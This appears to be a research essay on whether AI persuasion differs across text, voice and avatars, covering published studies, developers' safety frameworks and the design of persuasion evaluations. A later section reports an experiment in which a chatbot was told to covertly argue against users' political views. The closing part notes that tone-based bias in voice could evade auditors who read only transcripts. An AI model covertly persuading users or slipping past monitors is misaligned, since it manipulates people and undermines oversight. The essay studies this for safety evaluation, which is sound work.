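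The MIT experiment had no voice-only group, but a smaller study did. In *Future You* (Albrecht, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 92 Americans talked with an AI for about seven to ten minutes. In three groups of 23, the AI played the participant 30 years in the future, using a life story it had generated from their questionnaire answers. One group typed, another heard a clone of their own voice, and the third heard the clone and saw their artificially aged face move as it spoke. A control group talked with a neutral voice assistant.

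The main outcome was future self-continuity, which is how connected people feel to the person they will become. One part of it is vividness, or how clearly they can picture that person.

| | Text | Voice | Avatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future self-continuity, compared with control | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Vividness, compared with control | 0.86 | 0.88 | 1.08 |
| How realistic the AI seemed (average rating) | 5.71 | 5.55 | 5.41 |
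| Messages reflecting on life and the future | 18.7% | 26.0% | 31.1% |

All three versions increased future self-continuity compared with the control, and they did not differ significantly from one another. But with 23 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more between channels, so it could easily have missed an advantage as large as the one the unnamed woman had over text.

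The text and voice groups also saw the aged portrait, as a still image, so comparing the avatar group with the voice group tested only the effect of movement. Some participants noticed delays and lip movements that didn't match the speech. A better-animated avatar might have had a larger effect.

Feeling connected to one's future self is different from being persuaded about an issue. Someone who wants to picture themselves at 60 can learn something from an aged version of their own face, so the face may be an argument in the Elaboration Likelihood Model's sense. If moving faces made little difference even here, that is only very weak evidence against a large effect elsewhere, because the sample was small.

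Conversation topics did vary with the channel. Career and business advice made up 52.6% of messages in the text group, while people using voice or the avatar spent more of the conversation on broader reflections about life.

Hamada and Gu (2026), in *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI*, describe Deskmate, software that adds an avatar to an existing voice AI such as ChatGPT's without altering the service. It could help researchers isolate the effect of a face by letting them compare no avatar, a still figure and one whose mouth moves with the speech. Hamada and Gu haven't yet tested how the avatar affects people.

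They point out that comparing groups would measure the avatar's total effect, including any changes in what the user and the AI say. Measuring the direct effect of the face would still require a fixed script or recording. Researchers can't isolate that effect by adjusting afterwards for how interesting each conversation was, because the avatar may have affected that too.

### When an avatar replaces a doctor

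Other experiments compare an avatar with a human speaker in the same format. They test the effect of a message's source, so they can't show whether an avatar is more persuasive than text, but they help explain how people respond to an artificial face.

In *The detachment of responsibility* (Wang, Wu and Ni, 2026), 211 Chinese participants watched a short video recommending screening for pancreatic cancer. The speaker was either a real man or a digital copy of him, and appeared as either a hospital oncologist or a video blogger. The researchers told everyone that the real man had written the message. Intention to be screened averaged 5.80 out of 7 with the human speaker and 5.44 with the avatar, a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations.

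People also considered the avatar less responsible for the accuracy and consequences of the message, which statistically accounted for the gap in intention. Perceived responsibility dropped nearly three times as much for the doctor as for the blogger. Linking that difference to screening depends on a model that assumes responsibility affects intention, but people reported both after the video.

Sartore and Signori found no such loss of intention in *Splitting Source Evaluation and Compliance*. They showed 338 women aged 40 to 80 a recommendation to have a mammogram or start psychotherapy. The recommendation came from either a human professional or a realistic avatar of her, identified as an AI.

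| | Human | AI avatar |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 5.73 | 5.08 |
| Accuracy | 5.64 | 5.25 |
| Intention to follow the advice | 4.72 | 4.82 |

The women trusted the avatar less but were just as willing to follow its advice. The study was large enough that a disadvantage of more than about 0.15 standard deviations is unlikely, so chance alone doesn't easily explain why its result differs from that of the pancreatic cancer study.

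One explanation Sartore and Signori suggest is that other studies concealed the AI or only partly disclosed it, while theirs was open about it. But the avatar videos in the pancreatic cancer study carried a "generated by AI" label, and Wang and colleagues excluded people who misidentified the speaker. The pancreatic cancer result may also reflect a reaction to the label as much as to the avatar's appearance.

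The other explanation is that people give the source less weight when they feel involved in the topic, as the Elaboration Likelihood Model predicts. This is plausible for women at or near the age for routine mammograms. Wang and colleagues' participants were 32 on average and mostly unfamiliar with pancreatic cancer, so they may have felt less involved and relied more on the speaker.

But neither study measured involvement, and Sartore and Signori had no low-stakes topic for comparison. They think content mattered more than the source because intention was much higher for mammograms (5.50) than for psychotherapy (4.11). But more of these women may already have planned to have a mammogram, and the study couldn't rule this out because it had no group without a message. The effect of the source on intention also differed slightly between the two topics, so the avatar may not have been equally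 effective for both.

### Presence and eeriness

Social presence is an obvious explanation for an avatar's advantage. In *Artificial social influence via human-embodied AI agent interaction in immersive virtual reality*, Lim, Schmälzle and Bente (2024) had 60 people discuss health with an AI coach that was either a text chatbot or an avatar in a virtual living room. Social presence averaged 3.16 out of 5 with the avatar and 2.81 with text. The difference was larger for the feeling of being in the same place as the coach (3.49 versus 2.58).

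After the conversation, the researchers offered participants a snack and recorded whether they chose a healthy one. They compared participants whose avatar matched their gender with those whose avatar didn't, but they didn't compare the choices of avatar and text users. The study therefore shows that an avatar in a headset can increase social presence, but does not show that it led participants to choose healthier snacks.

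Lim and colleagues also cite a 2007 study by Skalski and Tamborini, in which a virtual agent gave people a message about blood pressure. Social presence affected how people processed the message, which in turn affected their intention to have their blood pressure tested. This fits the idea that presence can change elaboration, but the MIT experiment measured neither presence nor elaboration.

Eeriness could make an avatar less persuasive. According to the "uncanny valley" hypothesis, a figure that looks almost human can be more unsettling than one that is clearly artificial. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn gave their avatars softened, cartoon-like features to avoid this, but didn't measure whether it worked.

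There is little evidence so far that eeriness makes avatars less persuasive. Sartore and Signori report that their AI avatar seemed eerier than the human but produced the same intentions. However, they give eeriness scores of 4.38 for the avatar and 5.25 for the human, so the avatar was eerier only if lower scores mean more eeriness. In the pancreatic cancer study, the avatar's lower persuasiveness was not significantly linked to how natural the speaker seemed, but was partly explained by perceived warmth.

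### Does this look like cue-driven change?

Some of the MIT results suggest that a peripheral cue influenced people. The chatbot used the same facts as the avatars but had no effect, while the unnamed woman changed people's choices without a detectable change in their attitudes. The cue could have been social presence or a pleasant voice, but not credibility, because people found the two agents equally credible.

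But a cue in the Elaboration Likelihood Model works by changing attitudes. If attitudes stayed the same, the spoken conversation may only have made packaging easier to notice, or made people more willing to go along with the agent. Similarly, in the petition experiments with text chatbots, the conversations that changed attitudes most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures.

People who have to answer aloud may also elaborate more, thinking harder about what they buy than people who type short replies. That would explain the advantage over text without any difference in credibility, although more thinking should probably have changed attitudes too.

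Researchers would need lists of participants' thoughts to distinguish these explanations. If avatar users listed more thoughts about packaging than text users, the avatar probably increased elaboration. If they listed no more but still made more sustainable choices, a cue or social pressure would be a more likely explanation.

They would also need to vary the quality of the agents' arguments. The Thunberg avatar told one participant that a refill pouch uses about 75% less plastic than a new bottle, which is a fairly strong argument for buying the pouch. A weak argument might be that pouches look tidier on a shelf.

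Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn could run a rougher check with their existing data. They measured need for cognition, or how much people enjoy thinking, before the conversations, but used it only as a control variable. If the avatars worked as cues, their advantage should be smaller among people who score high on this measure. With about 95 people in each group, though, the test would probably detect only a large interaction.

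## How should an evaluation of persuasion treat the channel?

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks that list the dangerous capabilities they look for and the results that would require extra safeguards. Developers disagree about whether the list should include persuasion, and their decision affects whether anyone tests for it before a release, in text or any other channel.

### What the safety frameworks cover

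OpenAI made persuasion one of four risk categories in its first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, and used that framework to rate GPT-4o separately for text and voice. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped the category because OpenAI decided that persuasion did not fit its criteria, which cover only risks of severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI still bans the use of its products to manipulate political views and monitors them for misuse. A researcher at RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

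OpenAI promised in August 2026 to develop the framework further (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*). It was still using the framework to assess a new model in September, according to its *Path to Astra*.

OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and follows the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework does cover "harmful manipulation", such as influence operations and election interference. But OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and sets no capability levels for manipulation, though it does for cyberattacks and weapons. OpenAI also thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The framework's passages on manipulation don't mention the channel.

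A template framework from METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes the same four risks: manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* includes harmful manipulation among its capability levels for misuse. The level applies to models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviours" in high-stakes contexts, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. That definition covers the size of the change and its context but doesn't specify the channel.

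Google DeepMind also tests manipulation with human participants. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) studied 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India, with conversations about public policy, finance and health. They built the method around specific contexts, and an evaluator could treat the channel as part of the context.

Two of OpenAI's rules for other dangerous capabilities would also suit persuasion. OpenAI tests models at their most capable settings to try to bring out the full capability an attacker could get. By that standard, a persuasion evaluation should use the most persuasive channel available. OpenAI also reassesses an existing model when a significant new feature makes the old assessment outdated. A realistic voice or avatar could be such a feature.

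### A chatbot against a video

A study can easily mix the channel with other differences, as a recent benchmark did. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared AI models with political campaign videos. In the first of its two experiments, in August 2025, some participants watched a 30- to 60-second video of a person arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition at public colleges. Others discussed the proposal in text with one of four AI models. A control group watched an unrelated video.

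The human video raised support for the proposal by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. On a second issue, the minimum wage, a fault left the human video blank, so Chen and colleagues substituted a result from an earlier study, adjusted for differences between the samples. The resulting estimates were 5.9 points for the video and 13.6 for the chatbots.

This is useful to a campaign choosing between advertisements and a chatbot, the comparison Chen and colleagues wanted to make. It doesn't show whether AI argues better than people, or whether text is more persuasive than video. The typical chatbot wrote 614 words, while a speaker at an ordinary pace would say 75 to 150 in the time the video lasted. Participants could also answer the chatbot but not the video.

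The large experiments with political clips found that video was slightly more persuasive than a transcript, so the channel may have put the chatbots at a small disadvantage. But the extra words and the chance to reply probably helped them.

Researchers could separate the differences by adding three groups between the video and the chatbot, so that only one thing changes at each step:

| What participants receive | What changes from the row above |
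|---|---|
| A person's video | – |
| A transcript of the video | Channel |
| A text of the same length written by AI | Author of the arguments |
| A text of about 600 words written by AI | Length |
| A text conversation with the AI | Chance to reply |

Evaluators would also have to give every group the same information about the author, because an AI label can change how people respond. Even then, each comparison would measure a difference in only one setting. Extra length might help in text, for example, but bore people in a video.

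### Crossing the channel with the arguments and the stakes

A study that also tests the Elaboration Likelihood Model has to vary argument quality and involvement along with the channel. Crossing three channels (text, voice and avatar) with strong or weak arguments and high or low involvement gives twelve groups. The average difference between channels isn't enough to test the model, because a voice can make people think less about the arguments but also act as a pleasant cue, leaving the average unchanged.

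The researchers could assign involvement as Petty and colleagues did in 1981, by changing when a proposal would take effect and whom it would affect. For instance, some participants could read that their own council may introduce a parking charge next year, and others that a distant council may do so in ten years. This works best for unfamiliar local proposals. The researchers can't randomly assign how much people care about well-known issues such as immigration, so they would have to ask participants how much they care. People who care about an issue also tend to know more about it, which would make any difference between the groups harder to interpret.

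Strong and weak scripts should have the same length, number of claims and difficulty. Otherwise a voice might seem to make people less sensitive to argument quality when it has only made long sentences harder to follow. The weak scripts should all have the same kind of fault, such as poor evidence. The evaluation should use many scripts on many issues, since a result from two or three could depend on their wording.

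This part of the study can show whether the channel changes how people respond to good and bad arguments, and whether the effect depends on what they have at stake. It doesn't measure how often an AI makes bad arguments in practice.

### Fixed scripts and free conversation

The twelve groups should all receive fixed scripts. Readers, listeners and viewers would get the same words, and the avatar would use the same voice as the voice-only version. Any difference in opinion between readers, listeners and viewers would then come from the delivery. Some listeners should be able to pause and replay the recording, because otherwise the study can't separate the effect of the voice's sound from the effect of being unable to control the pace.

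A fixed script can't answer objections, so it leaves out much of what makes a chatbot persuasive. A second part of the study should therefore let the AI adapt freely in each channel, with the same goal of persuading the user. People would type to the text version and speak to the voice and avatar versions. They should use the product as the developer intends to release it, including any on-screen transcript. A control group in each channel would talk with the AI about something unrelated.

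Testing the deployed system in each channel measures its capability, but can't isolate the cause of a difference between channels. If the voice version did worse, the cause could be its delivery, its shorter replies or the users' spoken objections.

Comparing the two parts can narrow this down. Suppose voice beats text by one point with fixed scripts but loses by two points in free conversation. Unless the gap is due to chance, something about free conversation must make voice less persuasive relative to text. To test whether the AI's choice of words is the cause, researchers could give new participants transcripts of the spoken and typed conversations. If the spoken ones persuaded readers less, the AI probably made a weaker case when it spoke.

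The evaluation also needs a rule for conversation length, and each choice favours a different channel. A ten-minute limit favours text, because the AI can deliver more words in that time. An equal number of turns lets spoken conversations run longer. To estimate real capability, it makes most sense to let people stop when they want, up to a generous limit, and pay them the same regardless of when they stop.

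The instructions to the AI may need to differ between channels as well. Chen and colleagues found that telling models to rely on information made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly more persuasive but cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points. A list of facts that works in writing may also fail when read aloud. An evaluator could try several instructions in each channel with a small group, then use the best one for each channel in the main study. Using the best text instruction in every channel may underestimate how persuasive voice can be.

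### Recording words, claims and time

Researchers should record how many words the AI and the user produce, how many fact-checkable claims the AI makes and how long the conversation lasts. For voice, they also need to know where users interrupt, because a transcript may include sentences that the user never heard.

These records can show that a talking AI made half as many claims as a writing one, but not that making fewer claims caused a difference in persuasion. Adjusting the results for the number of claims wouldn't show this either, because a sceptical user may demand more evidence and still be harder to persuade. Showing it requires an experiment that assigns the number of claims.

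Software can also check whether the AI changes its style between channels. *Persuasion Index* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that scores English text on 15 aspects of persuasion, such as evidence, politeness and urgency. Many of its scores depend on how often certain words or patterns appear per 100 tokens. A long written reply can therefore get the same evidence score as a short spoken one, even if it contains five times as much evidence. Researchers would still need to count claims.

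The program also can't detect tone of voice, and it measures signs of reasoning rather than the quality of the reasoning. Nor can we tell the route to persuasion from the words alone, because a large number of arguments can also work as a cue.

### Measuring what people think

For evidence of elaboration, participants should list the thoughts they had about the message. They should give their opinions first, because listing thoughts could prompt new ones. Everyone should type the list, and the people who classify the thoughts shouldn't know which channel each list came from. Even then, participants may leave out thoughts they have forgotten or find embarrassing.

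Sensitivity to argument quality doesn't depend on that kind of report. But a smaller gap in persuasion between strong and weak scripts in voice wouldn't show whether listeners were unable to think about the arguments or didn't want to. If the gap widens again when they can pause and replay, ability was probably the problem.

The two measures are most useful when they agree. If voice users listed as many thoughts as readers but responded less to argument quality, they may have been thinking about something other than the arguments, or misunderstanding what they heard. The thoughts they listed might show which.

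### Behaviour and a later survey

The petition experiments showed that attitudes and actions can respond to different techniques, so the study should include a real choice, such as whether to sign a petition or donate part of a bonus. Participants should make this choice on a separate page, once the AI is no longer present, to reduce the pressure to please a talking figure. The control groups should get the same choice. The result will apply mainly to easy actions, because signing a petition takes a minute and is a poor guide to whether someone would change their vote or invest their savings.

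A second survey, perhaps a month later, would show how much of each channel's effect remains. It may not test the Elaboration Likelihood Model's prediction about durability, because the researchers can't guarantee that the channels will change opinions by similar amounts. The survey is still worth doing for a safety evaluation, because an effect that disappears within days is less worrying for an election several months away.

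Dropout is a problem if the channel affects who leaves. Someone who disliked the avatar may ignore the second invitation, so researchers should compare the starting opinions and first results of each group's returning participants.

### How many people would the study need?

The answer depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Assume that participants rate their agreement from 0 to 100, and that their final ratings have a standard deviation of 18 points after accounting for their starting opinions. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* points between two groups, with the usual two-sided 5% test, the number of people in each group is:

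n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 18² ÷ d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For a 3-point difference, the formula gives about 565 people per group. Testing an interaction requires more people because it combines four averages, each with its own error. This doubles the number of people per group, and there are twice as many groups.

| What the study should detect | People per group | Total |
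|---|---|---|
| A 3-point difference between two channels | 565 | 1,130 |
| A 3-point interaction between two channels and argument quality | 1,130 | 4,520 |
| A 1.5-point interaction of the same kind | 4,520 | About 18,000 |
| A 3-point change in that interaction between low and high involvement | 2,260 | About 18,000 |

A 3-point interaction would be quite large. If strong scripts beat weak ones by 10 points in text, a voice would have to shrink that advantage by 30% to produce it. A 15% reduction would produce a 1.5-point interaction. Researchers can improve their chances of detecting an interaction by making the weak scripts weaker. If the advantage in text were 20 points, the same 15% reduction would produce a 3-point interaction, which would take a quarter as many people to detect as a 1.5-point one.

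Adding involvement doesn't have to make the study larger if the researchers only want to know how the channel interacts with argument quality and with involvement separately. With 565 people in each of the twelve groups, every combination of channel and argument quality has 1,130 people. The total for the fixed scripts is 6,780, which is enough to detect a 3-point interaction between channel and argument quality when comparing any two channels. Correcting for the three pairs of channels would raise the total by about a third.

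The free conversations would need at least 565 people in each channel, plus a control group of the same size divided between the channels. That adds 2,260 people and brings the study to about 9,000 before any correction. Paying each participant $4 for a 20-minute session would cost about $36,000.

The later survey and the petition are harder to fit into this budget. If only 40% of a 3-point difference remains after a month, researchers need about 3,500 people per channel to detect the remaining 1.2 points. If 70% of participants return, the study would have to start with about 5,000 per channel. Detecting a rise in petition signing from 40% to 45% would take about 1,500 people per channel.

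A study with 565 people in each channel has a margin of error of about 2 points. Even if it found that voice and text were equally persuasive on average, voice could still be up to about 2 points more or less persuasive than text.

An evaluation could save money by having each person respond to several scripts on different issues, as participants in the large video experiments did. With four scripts each, it could need about 4,500 people instead of 18,000, if a person's responses to different scripts are largely unrelated. But people who hear the same voice four times may get used to it, and they may judge a weak script more harshly after a strong one.

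### What a paid study leaves out

All the sample sizes above assume that people sit through the persuasion. A field experiment from November 2026 shows how much that assumption matters. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot platform and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups.

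For one group, the researchers told the chatbot to argue quietly against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end of the eight weeks, people in one of these two groups each had a single conversation with an AI that openly argued against their view.

| | Effect on attitudes | Estimated shift in a vote on a $1,500 monthly income |
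|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One overt conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect was so small that its 95% interval just reached zero, partly because people rarely encountered the persuasion. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen the chatbot mention basic income, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. Even then, 40% of the group never saw the chatbot mention it, and the topic came up in only about 3.4% of conversations.

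Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations even among people who received at least one persuasive conversation because of the covert instructions, so the rarity of such conversations doesn't fully explain the small effect. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings for persuasion also received more of it but weren't persuaded more.

The covert messages were also short. Sentences that mentioned basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt conversation. Some of the effect may also have worn off before the survey. Among people with an opening in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect of receiving the persuasion was 0.14 standard deviations. That figure is only suggestive, because what people did during the study determined who was in this group.

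A side experiment suggests that the subtle instructions could work when the conversation was about the subject itself. The researchers told the chatbot to present social media favourably and paid participants to discuss social media with it. Attitudes shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 of that shift remained three weeks later.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, similarly argues that, across the research as a whole, the best evidence comes from people paid to sit down with a chatbot, while in ordinary life getting people's attention is the hard part. Velez and colleagues came closer to ordinary life, but they also paid participants, who had to hold at least ten conversations a week.

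Paid participants may read or listen more carefully than someone asking an AI for a recipe. The Elaboration Likelihood Model predicts that cues such as a pleasant voice matter more, relative to the arguments, when people think less about the message. A paid study could therefore underestimate how much the voice matters in casual use. It could also overestimate the advantage of being able to reread a text, since many people at home won't do so.

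The field experiment can't test this prediction. The covert and overt conversations differed in length, timing and openness, and people chose whether to use the platform's voice option. Comparing those who spoke with those who typed would therefore mix the effect of voice with differences between the two groups.

Second, a channel may change how often persuasion happens. Suppose a text conversation shifts opinion by 10 points and a spoken one by 9, but 5% of text users and 10% of voice users have such a conversation. The average shift across all users is then 0.5 points for text and 0.9 for voice, so voice would have nearly twice the effect despite looking weaker in a laboratory. These numbers are invented, and the difference could just as easily go the other way.

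A listener can't skip a sentence as easily as a reader can, so a remark about basic income in the middle of a spoken answer may be harder to avoid. But someone who is cooking while the AI talks may not listen to it. An evaluator could study this by giving people an unrelated task, such as planning a trip, and having the AI raise an issue in passing by text or by voice. A short quiz afterwards would show how many people noticed the remark.

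To study longer use, the developer could randomly encourage some users but not others to try voice, then compare everyone in the two groups. If the encouragement raised voice use by only 50 percentage points, a 3-point effect among those who switched would appear as a 1.5-point difference between the groups, so the study would need about 2,260 people in each group instead of 565. It would measure the effect on people who switch when asked, who may be the group a developer launching a voice feature most wants to know about.

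### Is it worth testing every channel?

The best argument for testing voice and avatars is that developers sell them and no one can reliably predict their effect from text results. The direct comparisons so far are too small, and too often about brands, to show how much to adjust those results. With human speakers, video is more persuasive than text by about a tenth of a standard deviation. That difference would be 1.8 points on the scale used here, which could matter for a product with millions of users.

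But the channel may matter less than other things a study could pay to measure. In the field experiment, an overt conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, switching AI models changed the effect on views about immigration by up to 3.6 points. A developer with a limited research budget might learn more from measuring how often its users discuss politics than from comparing three ways of delivering the same argument.

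Speed is another difficulty. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI argues that more frequent releases call for evaluations it can run at scale, and it relies largely on automated tests. A persuasion study needs human participants, and a developer may not be willing to wait a month for the second survey.

Monitoring after release, which OpenAI prefers, avoids the delay. It is good at finding organised misuse, and Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers, where outside auditors can look for it. But monitoring doesn't measure how far users' opinions have moved, because it has no control group. A transcript of a voice conversation also omits the tone, so an auditor who reads only the words could miss a system that sounds warm when it describes one candidate and flat when it describes another.

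A reasonable compromise is for the developer to test free-text conversations for each major model and run the full comparison of channels only when the voice or avatar technology changes substantially. The developer can then use the last comparison to estimate the effect in other channels, as long as the estimate includes the uncertainty from both tests. Suppose text shifts opinion by 9 points, give or take 1, and the last comparison found voice 1 point more persuasive, give or take 2.1. The estimate for voice is then 10 points, with a range of about 7.7 to 12.3.

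If the developer had decided that 12 points would require extra safeguards, the text result alone would look safe, but the estimate for voice would not rule out reaching that threshold. That would be a good reason to test voice directly. Another would be that people mainly talk to the product, as with a phone agent or a companion, because a text test would then measure something few users do.
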